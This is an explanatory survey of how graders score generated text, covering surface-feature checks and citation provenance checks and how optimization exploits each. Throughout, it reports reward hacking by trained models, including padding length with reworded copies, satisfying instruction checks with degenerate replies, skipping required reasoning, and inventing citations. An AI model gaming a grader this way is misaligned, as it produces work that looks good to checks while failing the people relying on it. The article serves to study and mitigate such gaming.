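# Surface-feature checks and provenance checks in grading generated text, and how each is gamed

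## What a grader checks and how a score can be gamed

A grader is any procedure, program or model that scores generated text. Developers of language models depend on graders because the models write more than people could read. Some graders check only the text itself, such as its length, layout, wording and number of citations. Others compare each citation with its source. Both kinds can go wrong once something pushes scores upward, which nearly always happens because people usually use graders to get higher scores.

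### Why the grading is automatic

The most familiar use of a grader is in a benchmark, which scores models' answers to a fixed set of tasks and ranks the models. A grader can also select which answer a user sees. The system drafts, say, sixteen answers to a question and shows only the one with the highest score. In training, the score becomes a reward, and the model changes in whatever way raises it. Training needs a huge number of grades. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 12,519 medical questions, with 16 answers to each and five passes through the set. That comes to about a million answers, each checked against a list of criteria written for its question.

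Volume is only part of the reason. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) that human preferences are noisy and hard to observe. Truthfulness also has no simple algorithmic definition. So developers build a stand-in from things that a program or another model can compute.

The optimizer is whatever pushes the score up, such as a training run, the selection of the best of many samples, or a person who rewrites a prompt until the number improves. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises while the quality it stands for falls. For example, in one of the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, judges who had the list of criteria preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. When the same three judge models rated overall quality without the list, they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point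 scale, the answers gained 1.07 points in completeness but lost 0.85 in factual correctness and 2.91 in conciseness. The grader in that run was fairly good, agreeing with a stronger panel on about 92% of criteria, so much of the problem was probably what the criteria left out.

### Why a stand-in comes apart from the real thing

This is usually called Goodhart's law: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, model the law economically, building on Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 analysis of workers with several tasks, some of them hard to measure. In their model, a system divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities, and the grader measures fewer of them than the designer cares about. If a fraction λ of the system's behaviour follows the score and the rest follows the designer's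 real priorities, a measured quality has an effective weight of λr + (1 − λ)w, where w is its real importance and r its weight in the score. An unmeasured quality has a weight of only (1 − λ)w, so the system shifts effort away from it.

Suppose layout and accuracy are equally important (w = 1 for each), the grader measures only layout (r = 1), and λ is one half. If quality grows with the square root of effort, effort divides in proportion to the squares of the weights, 1 to 0.25. Layout then gets 80% of the effort and accuracy 20%, although an even split would have been best. The basic model assumes that each quality depends only on the effort spent on it. The loss could be smaller where better organisation also makes an answer more accurate.

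Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They called a score unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true value (here, the quality of the text). When the system may adopt any behaviour, including random mixtures, hardly any score qualifies. Either the score must rank behaviours exactly as the true value does, or one of the two must be the same for every outcome. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which restates these theorems and corrects one of them, preserves a more hopeful result. For a finite set of behaviours, under a mild condition, there is always an unhackable score that is not just a copy of the true value. Training adjusts a model by continuous small steps, which puts it nearer to the discouraging case. Even there, the theorem shows only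 that some change would raise the score and lower the quality, and whether a given optimizer will find that change is an empirical question.

A score can be gamed just by selecting among samples, with no training. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) compare picking the highest-scoring sample to an auction, where the winner tends to be a bidder who overestimated the prize. With more samples, the top-scoring answer is more likely to be one that the grader overrates. Under assumptions that cover this kind of selection, they prove that as the number of samples increases, true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once. It can rise and then fall, as people observe in practice, but the theorem also allows it to rise steadily or fall from the start, so its heading, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates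 the result.

### Training against a score

Reinforcement learning here is a loop in which the model writes answers, the grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. A common version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes several answers to one question, and each answer's reward counts only relative to the others. If the scores are 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is 0.6, so the last answer becomes more likely, the first two become less likely, and the third stays roughly where it was. Because the group average serves as the baseline, GRPO doesn't need a second network to estimate one, as *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

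If a grader raises every score in a group by the same amount, the increase cancels out, but a small bonus for one answer's extra heading does not. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard form, in which the program also divides by the spread of scores within the group. If three answers score 0.70 and a fourth scores 0.72 because of its heading, the fourth gets the same push as it would for a score of 0.90.

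Many training runs add a KL penalty, a cost for drifting away from the starting model. The optimizer then maximises the average score minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is the average, over texts from the trained model, of the logarithm of how much more probable each text is than it was under the starting model. A larger β keeps the trained model closer to the starting one. The penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, though recent runs sometimes omit it, according to *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). It does not guarantee this; Mahmoud and colleagues used one, with a small coefficient of 0.01, and still got the results above. A stronger penalty can also reduce accuracy. In an experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), raising β to 0.3 cut accuracy from 0.978 to 0.821. Among the answers that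 a grader accepts, some are right and some are hacks. The penalty holds the model to its starting mix of the two, which helps only if training would otherwise have made that mix worse.

### Checks on the text and checks on the sources

A surface-feature check is a test that a program can run on the text alone, such as a count of words, headings or citations. A provenance check compares the text with the sources it cites. Researchers have no settled vocabulary for the subject. Of the 134 papers that Schreieder, Schopf and Färber surveyed in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), 75% aim to "cite" evidence, 62% to "attribute" and 13% to "quote", with some overlap.

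Legal answers show why graders open the sources. *HARVE* (2026), a paper on making graders harder to fool, lists ways a legal answer can look authoritative without being sound, including invented cases and statutes, and real citations that do not support the argument. Either kind of citation raises a citation count as much as a valid one would.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, divide a provenance check into steps. A parser first breaks a report into pairs, each with a claim and a link it cites. An existence check then tests whether the cited page, paper or case is real and can be found; for a web page, a program requests the address and checks whether any content comes back. A relevance check tests whether the source is about the same subject as the claim, and a support check tests whether the source states or implies the claim. These last two checks require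 reading the source. The reader may be an entailment model, trained to tell whether one text follows from another, or an LLM judge, a general language model prompted for a verdict. Onweller and colleagues use LLM judges for both checks.

One sentence shows why all the steps are necessary. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, take it from a test report in which they had planted errors. It describes the Taylor series as "a finite sum of terms" used to approximate functions near a point, and cites an OpenStax calculus textbook.

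The sentence looks fine on the surface because it is short and grammatical, the technical term is in its place, and a citation follows. Changing "finite" to "infinite" would not alter the length, layout or number of citations, so a check on those features has to give both versions the same grade. The sentence also passes the existence check, because the textbook is real and the link works, and the relevance check, because the book covers Taylor series. It fails only the support check, because the book defines a Taylor series as an infinite sum.

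The mistake is easy to make because the false claim about Taylor series is true of Taylor polynomials. According to Ximera, an online mathematics text hosted by Ohio State University, a Taylor polynomial contains "only a finite number of terms", whereas the series is a sum of infinitely many. The same text has an exercise in which the series for a cubic comes out as the cubic itself, so a checker that matched words without following the definition might well find apparent support for the false claim.

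When real citations fail, it is usually because the source doesn't support the claim. Among the commercial models that Onweller and colleagues tested in early 2026, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the sources supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model.

### True, supported, relied upon

Passing a support check does not show that a claim is true or that the model got it from the source. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) separates these properties with a question about the capital of Germany. The Berlin rows below use that example, and the Taylor series adds two cases in which the claim is false.

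| Claim and citation | True | Supported | Relied upon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin is the capital; the model took this from a document that states it, and cites that document | yes | yes | yes |
| Same claim, same document, but the model had the answer from its training and attached the citation afterwards | yes | yes | no |
| Same claim, again from training, with a citation to a document about Berlin's night-life | yes | no | no |
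| A Taylor series is finite; the model took this from lecture notes that contain the error | no | yes | yes |
| A Taylor series is finite; the model garbled a correct textbook passage | no | no | yes |

A support check measures only the middle column of the table. If the lecture notes are wrong, even a perfect support check will accept the wrong claim, so the choice of acceptable sources matters as much as the check does. Wallat and colleagues call a citation "faithful" only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document had a causal effect on the statement. The first two rows of the table describe cases with identical text, so comparing the text with the source cannot distinguish them. The difference matters in practice, since Khan and Bhuyan, in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026), put unfaithful citations at roughly one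 in seven on questions based on Wikipedia.

### Counting a checker's errors

Checkers make mistakes, and the standard measures of those mistakes are all calculated from one count. Suppose a careful reader checks 100 citations and finds 40 good ones, which support their claims, and 60 bad ones, which do not. Two automatic checkers, one strict and one lenient, then accept or reject each citation.

| | Strict checker | Lenient checker |
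|---|---|---|
| Good citations accepted | 30 | 36 |
| Good citations rejected | 10 | 4 |
| Bad citations accepted | 5 | 14 |
| Bad citations rejected | 55 | 46 |
| Precision | 30/35 = 86% | 36/50 = 72% |
| Recall | 30/40 = 75% | 36/40 = 90% |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 5/60 = 8% | 14/60 = 23% |
| False negative rate | 10/40 = 25% | 4/40 = 10% |

Precision is the share of accepted citations that are good. Recall is the share of good citations that the checker accepts. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It equals twice the number of good citations accepted, divided by the sum of that doubled number and the total number of errors. For the strict checker, F1 is 60/(60 + 5 + 10). The false positive rate is the share of bad citations that the checker accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of good citations that it rejects.

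The two checkers have the same F1 but would affect training quite differently. The lenient one rewards nearly a quarter of bad citations. The strict one withholds reward from a quarter of good ones, which, as Leung and colleagues warn, may teach a model to hedge too much or cite too little.

Published error rates aren't always comparable, because papers use different denominators. Mahmoud and colleagues report 10.3% false positives, 6.8% false negatives and 82.9% agreement for one grader on medical questions. These add up to 100%, so the error rates are shares of all decisions. By that measure, the strict checker above would have 5% false positives instead of 8%.

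Precision also depends on the share of citations that are bad, and an optimizer can change that share. If a training run drifts until 90 of every 100 citations are bad, the lenient checker, with its error rates unchanged, accepts 9 good citations and 21 bad ones. Its precision drops from 72% to 30%. The false positive rate would probably rise too, because the run rewards the bad citations that the checker accepts.

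## Checks on length, layout and wording

Surface-feature checks are usually the first checks a builder adds to a grader, and most take only a few lines of code. Some have a definite answer, such as whether a required section is present, while others depend on the choice of standard.

### Required format

A format check tests whether a text has the required parts in the required order. Part of its purpose is practical, because a program can't grade an answer that it can't find. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, also used one to discourage shortcuts on multiple-choice medical questions. Their prompt told the model to reason inside a marked block and then give a letter. In earlier work, models trained on such questions had sometimes announced the answer inside the block without any reasoning, or had put their reasoning somewhere else.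 The new reward was

R = 1.0 × B − 0.5 × A − 0.3 × S

B is 1 if the answer and its format are both right, 0 if only the format is right, and −1 if both are wrong. The definition doesn't cover correct answers in the wrong format, so anyone reusing it would have to choose a score for them. A is a penalty for giving the answer away in the reasoning block. A program converts the block into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with the vectors of stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, that similarity is the penalty. S is a fixed penalty for too many words before the block.

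| Model and test questions | Format violations, without → with penalties | Accuracy, without → with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, same exam as in training | 23% → 5% | 34% → 40% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, other health questions | 45% → 20% | 19% → 19% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, same exam as in training | 11% → 6% | 41% → 42% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, other health questions | 32% → 36% | 20% → 15% |

The penalties clearly helped Qwen, but Llama did worse on unfamiliar questions, though each test had only 200 questions. Llama had also broken the format in just 3% of exam answers before any fine-tuning, so on the exam the penalties mostly repaired damage from fine-tuning. A bigger worry is that the violation rate uses the same phrase comparison and word count as the penalties, so a model that skipped the reasoning in some other way would still have a low violation rate.

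### Length

Counting words is trivial, so the hard part is choosing the target. In *LongWriter-Zero*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write texts of several thousand words. A second language model read each request and predicted a suitable range, for example 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. If the range runs from a to b, and m is the maximum length, a text of n words earns the following reward.

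| Length of the text | Reward |
|---|---|
| Too short (n < a) | n / a |
| Within the range | 1 |
| Too long (n > b) | (m − n) / (m − b) |

The two slopes can differ a lot. If m is 12,000 words, an essay 700 words below the range earns 0.74, but one 700 words above it earns 0.92. A model that can't measure its length accurately therefore does better to write too much than too little.

Wu and colleagues put the length, format and writing-quality scores on a common scale and averaged them, so length and format together make up two-thirds of the weight. The finished model scored 8.69 out of 10 on a writing benchmark where the much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.55. Their comparisons remove the planning step and the extra pretraining but keep the length reward, so it is hard to say how much that reward contributed.

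A length score also depends on how the grader averages. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) had 18 current models attempt 112 everyday writing tasks up to ten times each. Their length score is the average excess over each task's upper limit, as a share of that limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro got the worst score, 19.2 out of 100, even though its median reply was 28% below the limit. Its score was so high because three of its 1,120 replies each ran to more than 2,100 words when the prompt had asked for 25 to 70. Capping each reply's excess before averaging would have lowered the score to 8.3.

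### Repetition

A program can check a single text for repeated runs of words or closely similar paragraphs. This check is necessary when length is rewarded, because the easiest way to reach 3,000 words is to write the same 500 words six times.

A grader that sees one text at a time can't detect repetition across texts. Roongta and colleagues therefore compared the first five words of a model's ten replies to the same task. They took the share of replies that used the most common opening, subtracted the one in ten that would remain if all ten openings differed, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 100. If seven of ten replies open identically, the score is (0.7 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or 67 out of 100. Mistral Large scored 91.2, against a median of 48.7. Some of this repetition is conventional politeness, since most of the repeated email openings greeted the recipient by name. But removing greetings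 lowered every model's score by less than nine points and hardly changed the ranking.

### Banned words and phrases

Builders often write lists of banned phrases from memory, but counting is more systematic. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing from each model and divided the frequency of each word and phrase by its frequency in human writing. In stories by Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" appeared 85,513 times as often as in human text. The resulting lists of overused words and phrases were similar within a model family but differed between families, so a list made for one model may miss those that another overuses.

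Enforcing the list can lower writing quality or slow generation. The crudest method blocks the first word-piece of each banned phrase, so a ban on "catatonic" may also block every other word that begins with the piece "cat". With 8,000 banned patterns, this cut Gemma's writing quality to 28 out of 100. Paech and colleagues built a sampler that, when a banned phrase appears, goes back to where it began and picks another word. It removed every banned pattern without hurting quality, but slowed generation by 69% to 96%. They also tried training the model to avoid the patterns. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts, removed about 80% of the patterns but lowered quality by 6 to 15 points. Their own training method, which adjusts only the word-piece that would begin a banned phrase, removed 83% to 92% and kept quality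 within 1% of the original.

Putting the list in a prompt takes less work, but it can backfire. *Designing an AI Agent That Does Not Tutor* (2026) describes a physics-questioning agent whose designers wanted it to stop praising students. They gave it a list of forbidden phrases, and it praised students more. They then replaced the list with a few permitted openings and one principle, that a reply to a correct answer should be indistinguishable from a reply to a wrong one. After that, none of 16 test replies contained praise. The test was tiny, and it combined two changes, so it doesn't show how much each one helped.

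Phrase lists also go out of date. *SlopBench* scores 17 constructions, each from 0 at the human rate or below to 100 at three times that rate. The median model now uses "delve" and "tapestry" no more often than people do. Only the em dash showed a large gap between models and people in every kind of writing. Even that gap may partly reflect the comparison texts, which include old office emails and tweets that almost never use em dashes.

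### Layout and readability

Layout rules limit features such as headings, bullet points, bold text and emojis. They can also test how evenly a text is divided. Roongta and colleagues measured how much paragraph lengths vary within a reply and compared this with human writing. The test worked only for email. They could not recover paragraphs from their blog posts and tweets, and paragraph lengths in human chat messages varied so little that every model passed.

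Rudolf Flesch's 1948 reading-ease score is 206.835 minus 1.015 times the average number of words per sentence, minus 84.6 times the average number of syllables per word. Correcting "finite" to "infinite" in the false claim about Taylor series adds a syllable, which lowers the score of a 20-word sentence by about four points. An optimizer could raise the score by splitting sentences in half, whether or not the result was easier to follow.

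Other plausible measures can favour the models over human writers. Roongta and colleagues had planned to penalise a narrow vocabulary, but all 18 models used a more varied vocabulary than the human texts in every kind of writing. It is also unclear whether readers care about the features that remained. Visitors to a website chose the sloppier of two texts, and the resulting ratings of the models had a correlation of −0.12 with the automatic scores (uncertainty range −0.55 to 0.37). The ratings were so noisy that they would have looked much the same if all the models had been equally sloppy.

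### Rules against known habits

Despite these problems, surface-feature checks are worth using. Code can count words in a million answers with very little compute, and it gives the same result every time. When Roongta and colleagues reran their scorer on the published texts, it reproduced the published scores exactly. People can also trace an odd score to its cause, as they did with the three overlong replies, which is much harder to do with an LLM judge's score. Once someone has noticed a bad habit, a rule against it works immediately.

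*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) gives the best recent evidence that such rules help in training. The team trained one model to reply to counselling patients and another to write short stories. The grader for both was a reward model, a network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people would prefer. With that grader alone, the share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

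They then repeated the runs with rules that changed during training. Every five steps, a large language model read 32 recent answers with their scores and could add one rule against a habit that the reward model seemed to favour. A smaller model checked every answer against the current rules and deducted half a point for each one broken. Rules were dropped once no sampled answer broke them.

| Benchmark | Reward model alone, peak → end | With rules, peak → end |
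|---|---|---|
| Counselling (MindEval) | 3.69 → 3.37 | 3.92 → 3.80 |
| Stories (EQ-Bench Creative Writing) | 58.9 → 54.8 | 62.1 → 60.5 |

The model that wrote the rules also judged the counselling benchmark, so its scores could have favoured the runs that followed those rules. But a different judge, Kimi K3, ranked the two runs in the same order.

The main drawback is the compute needed for checking. With 512 answers in each of 200 steps, the smaller model had to read about 100,000 answers per run, whereas a check done in code takes almost no compute. The rules also came late, so "okay" spread just as it had before until a rule named it.

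An alternative is to fix the reward model. Baldo and colleagues took the original set of about 30,000 training pairs, added about 15,000 aimed at the habits they had found, and started again. The benchmark score still rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and most of the habits that appeared were new. So a list of known habits seems useful mainly for stopping those habits, and a person or model has to keep extending it.

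Developers also write style rules into a rubric for an LLM judge, as Moonshot did for its Kimi K2 model. According to *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025), one copy of the model used three rubrics to compare pairs of answers from another copy. The main rubric covered qualities such as clarity and relevance.

### Meeting the letter of the rule

A model can satisfy a surface-feature check without doing what the check's author wanted. Paech and colleagues cite a 2023 benchmark in which models got past word bans by changing spellings slightly or using closely related words. *LongWriter-Zero* penalized overlapping sentences and repeated runs of words, but the model still sometimes reached its target length by inserting lightly reworded copies of earlier passages.

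IFBench, a benchmark of instruction following, adds a rule to each request, such as to include exactly five numbers, and uses code to check whether the reply obeys. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro met that rule with the reply "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and earned full marks. LLM judges gave the reply 2.00 out of 10 for quality, compared with 9.33 for the model's answer to the same request without the rule.

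Training on these checks makes the problem worse. Yoon and colleagues trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in five set-ups and rewarded them only for following the rules. Average compliance rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, while average answer quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (2025), the paper that introduced IFBench, suggests limiting the damage by adding a general reward model's score as a second signal. The model it trained this way followed slightly fewer rules than one trained on the rules alone, but did better on a benchmark of general answers. However, the added score also brings in the reward model's own weaknesses.

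Yoon and colleagues instead used the original model to measure how probable the reply would be if the request had not included the rule. "No. 0 1 2 3 4," is an improbable answer to almost any question. Simply rewarding high probability led models to produce predictable filler such as repeated phrases, so they set a range. The lower end is the probability of the original model's reply to the request with the rule, and the upper end is that of its reply to the request alone. A reply inside the range earns a small bonus if it obeys at least one rule, and a reply above the range earns nothing. This kept quality at 4.59 and raised compliance to 34.6, preserving slightly more than two-fifths of the gain in compliance.

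A list of criteria can have the same weakness as a single rule. In the lists that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, most of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a topic, a disclaimer or a kind of formatting. Long, heavily formatted answers can earn those points. During training, scores on these criteria rose a lot, while scores on criteria that required checking a fact or leaving something out stayed flat or fell.

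### When the grader's taste becomes the target

The other failure can occur without any rule, when a grader happens to like some feature of style and training produces more of it. From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit partly to training for a "Nerdy" personality option, in which the company had unknowingly given especially high rewards to creature metaphors. A single goblin was harmless, and no sharp drop in a benchmark score revealed the problem. The model in *LongWriter-Zero* similarly began using formulaic openings such as "Early morning" and impressive-sounding terms that the text didn't need, because the writing-quality grader scored both highly.

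Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured this kind of preference directly. For each feature, such as bold text, they collected 200 answers that contained it and paired each with a copy that didn't. A grader with no preference about format should choose the version with the feature about half the time, but GPT-4 Turbo chose it far more often.

| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with it |
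|---|---|
| Bold text | 89.5% |
| Affirmative tone | 88.8% |
| Links | 87.3% |
| Emojis | 86.8% |
| Exclamation marks | 80.5% |
| Lists | 75.8% |

GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, so these figures may not hold for current judges. The rest of the study, on how a grader acquires such a preference and what training then does with it, depends less on the particular model.

Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 preference pairs from which they had removed all lists and bold text. A reward model trained on this data preferred lists 51% of the time, which is close to neutral. They then added pairs in which the preferred answer was the one with a list. About 500 of these, or 0.7% of the data, raised the preference for lists to 77.5%, and about 100 raised it to 71.5%. For bold text, adding pairs in the same 0.7% proportion raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%. A few careless annotators could easily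 supply that many pairs.

Training with the biased reward models made the writing more biased. Even the reward model trained on the cleaned data increased the use of bold text and lists in a Llama model that already favoured both. The effect was stronger when the reward model scored new answers written during training. After one round with 20,000 pairs of answers, a model trained this way used the favoured formats about as much as one trained on 60,000 pairs collected in advance, and by the end it used them considerably more. This fits Zhang and colleagues' explanation that adding a list is easier than improving the content.

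Deleting every pair that contained a list or bold text removed most of the bias, but it also removed 57% of the data, and the reward model's accuracy on a set of difficult conversations fell from 71.4% to 64.4%. A better method gave the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for formatting, and trained it to keep the quality output uncorrelated with the number of list items or bold words. The preference for bold text fell from 89% to 50.5% and the preference for lists from 92.5% to 53%, while accuracy on the difficult conversations was 72.8%. To use this method, the builder must already know which features to count.

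### Length and authority in LLM judges

LLM judges also favor certain surface features, the best known of which is length. In the comparisons that Zhang and colleagues collected from AlpacaEval, a benchmark with GPT-4 as its judge, preferred answers averaged 325 words and rejected ones 239. Human voters on Chatbot Arena, who saw different answers, also preferred longer ones, with averages of 192 words for preferred answers and 160 for rejected ones. Some of that preference may be justified, since a longer answer can be more complete.

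One needs to know which answer is better to separate bias from good judgment. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) defines length bias as a judge's accuracy when the longer answer is better, minus its accuracy when the shorter one is better. A judge that is right 85% of the time in the first case and 55% in the second has a length bias of 30 percentage points.

Judges also respond to signs of authority. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) cites studies in which judges favoured an authoritative tone regardless of factual correctness. The link test by Zhang and colleagues suggests something similar for citations. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with a link in 87% of otherwise identical pairs, while human voters showed no such preference. A judge with this preference would reward a citation for its appearance, much as a grader that counts citations does.

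Leaderboards usually correct for length statistically. AlpacaEval's length-controlled version fits a model of the judge's choices that includes the difference in length, then estimates how often each system would win if the lengths were equal. Layout can be corrected for too. When Zhang and colleagues ranked eight systems with their corrected reward model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first and Llama 3 70B fell from second to fifth. These corrections remove only the influence of the features they were built to cover. In 2024, researchers showed that a fixed reply unrelated to the question could top automatic leaderboards, including one that corrected for length.

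Newer judges still show style bias. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which tested ways to reduce bias, found style-bias scores from 0.10 to 0.76 before any correction. That range suggests that the choice of judge matters a great deal. The paper also warns that style bias could count against models trained on text with less formatting.

A biased judge can also reach a respectable accuracy if its bias usually favors the correct answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* tested judges of answers about images on a benchmark where the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases. The judges were right more than 65% of the time. On a rebalanced version, where the more informative answer was wrong in half the cases, their accuracy fell to slightly above chance. A judge that ignored the image and always chose the more informative answer would have scored 68% on the first version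 and 50% on the second.

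## Checking that cited sources exist

Counting references is a surface-feature check because it doesn't test whether they exist. An invented reference can have plausible authors, a real journal and a correctly formatted year, so it can pass for real until someone looks it up. If a grader only counts references, training could teach a model to supply real or invented ones, whichever are easier to produce.

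### Do models invent references because it pays?

Naboulsi (2026) tested this idea in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* and published the hypotheses and planned analyses before querying any model. The 900 questions cover US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third concern well-known sources, and another third concern real but rarely cited sources that a model probably can't recall. The rest ask about works that don't exist, so any source a model offers for them is wrong.

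Twelve open-weight models from three families, of 8, 13 and 70 billion parameters, answered every question. Each family had a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and three versions from successive stages of post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Naboulsi used four prompts: the bare question, a request for at least two academic citations, a request for a long answer that didn't mention sources, and a note that admitting uncertainty is better than guessing. This produced 43,200 answers. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one invented citation.

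| | Question alone | Asked for citations |
|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% |

Asking for citations made post-trained models invent them more often and base models less often, and the difference between the two changes was 47.8 percentage points. Length explains only part of the rise, since asking for a long answer took the post-trained models' rate to about 45%. The fall among base models mostly reflects how little they cite, as only 5% to 21% of their answers overall contained a citation. Naboulsi later added three models, including a Qwen base model that invented citations in 72% of answers when asked for them, up from 48%. With all fifteen models, the difference was 41.5 points, and the rise among post-trained models was almost unchanged.

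On the questions about rarely cited sources, post-training also raised the share of answers with an invented citation from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final versions. Most of the rise came in the first stage, in which a model imitates example answers. No grader scores the model's own answers at that stage, so reward hacking is less likely to have caused most of the rise.

Naboulsi's main prediction about post-training failed. If models invent references because training rewards it, post-training should increase invented references most where a real source exists but the model can't recall it. The increase was about as large for well-known sources. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size with twelve models, and an 83% chance with fifteen. With fifteen, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction.

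In a separate experiment, Naboulsi tested what a careless grader would reward by training a preference model on four surface features of citations: number, formatting, author plausibility, and venue plausibility. The model had no information about whether a citation was real. Trained on answers from one post-training recipe and tested on answers from another, it chose the post-trained model's answer over the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52%, and 856 of those 904 pairs were ties. The preference model was therefore rewarding the number of citations, and how scholarly they looked added almost nothing.

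Naboulsi's verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven". The post-trained models may have been following instructions, since a model that must cite something and can't look anything up tends to invent a source. Settling the question would require changing the reward during training. Either way, a grader that rewards the number of references favours models that invent more of them. Across all twelve models, adding the note about uncertainty to the prompt cut the fabrication rate from 29% to 8% on rarely cited sources, and from 55% to 14% where no correct source existed.

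### The steps of a lookup

The table below combines two published procedures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) checked web links. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) checked academic references against Crossref, a large index of publications. The rule for authors and years comes from Naboulsi. A DOI is a permanent identifier for a publication.

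| Step | Rule | Can accept an invented source if | Can reject a real source if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request the link | An error code or failed connection counts against it | the site returns some page for every address | the site blocks programs or has moved the page |
| Look up the DOI | It exists, and its title is at least 90% similar to the cited one | the grader skips the title comparison | the DOI contains a typing error |
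| Search for the title | The best of ten candidates is at least 90% similar | a long title differs from a real one by a word | the index doesn't list the work |
| Compare authors and year | First author's surname matches, year within one | the other authors are wrong | the preprint and published version differ |
| Look for a dead link in a web archive | Any saved copy means that the page once existed | the archive saved an error page | the archive never saved the page |

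Blocked pages are the main difficulty in checking links. Many academic publishers refuse requests from programs, and in one of Rao and colleagues' datasets, 7% to 17% of links were refused, depending on the model. The team did not count these as failures. To justify this, they opened a sample of 383 refused links in a real browser, where 16% loaded normally and 84% still hit a paywall or a block. They count both groups as not dead. But a block shows only that the site is running, and an invented address on the same site might well be blocked too. If a training reward gave blocked links full credit, a model could learn to invent addresses on those sites. Failing blocked links would penalise genuine journal articles, so it is better to look up the article in an index.

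Rao and colleagues searched for dead links in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If the archive had a saved copy, they concluded that the page had gone offline, and if it had no copy from any date, that the model had probably invented the link. They describe their rates of invented links as lower bounds, but this is doubtful because a real page that the archive never saved also counts as invented.

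Whether a title with one wrong word passes the 90% threshold depends on the title's length. "Attention Is All You Want" gets one word wrong in the title of a famous paper, "Attention Is All You Need". On a plain character comparison, 21 of its 25 characters (84%) match, so it fails. Changing a four-letter word in a 100-character title leaves at least 96% of the characters the same, so the false title passes. A real reference that leaves out a long subtitle would fail on the same comparison. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) describes a stricter tool that accepts only exact matches. Published papers often have 30 to 100 references or more, and this tool leaves 5 to 10 per paper for a person to check.

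Abu Ahmad and colleagues leave authors and year out of their check because genuine references often disagree with Crossref on both. As a result, a real title with the wrong authors passes. Naboulsi asks whether the reference still identifies one real work. By this test, a misspelled surname beside a correct title is an ordinary mistake. A reference counts as invented if it pairs a real title with another paper's authors, or if its DOI leads to a different work.

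Court cases need their own index, because academic databases don't include them. Naboulsi used CourtListener, a database of US court opinions, and recorded any case missing from it as unverifiable. Counting those cases as invented would have misclassified many real but obscure opinions. Of the legal citations, 9.4% were unverifiable, compared with 0.1% of the academic ones. The check also needs to match the volume and page number to the case name, because they may belong to another case.

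A third verdict is useful outside law too. *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool for checking scientific manuscripts, labels each reference as validated, suspicious or impossible to validate. The last label covers sources such as unpublished manuscripts, which no index would normally list.

### How often reference checkers are wrong

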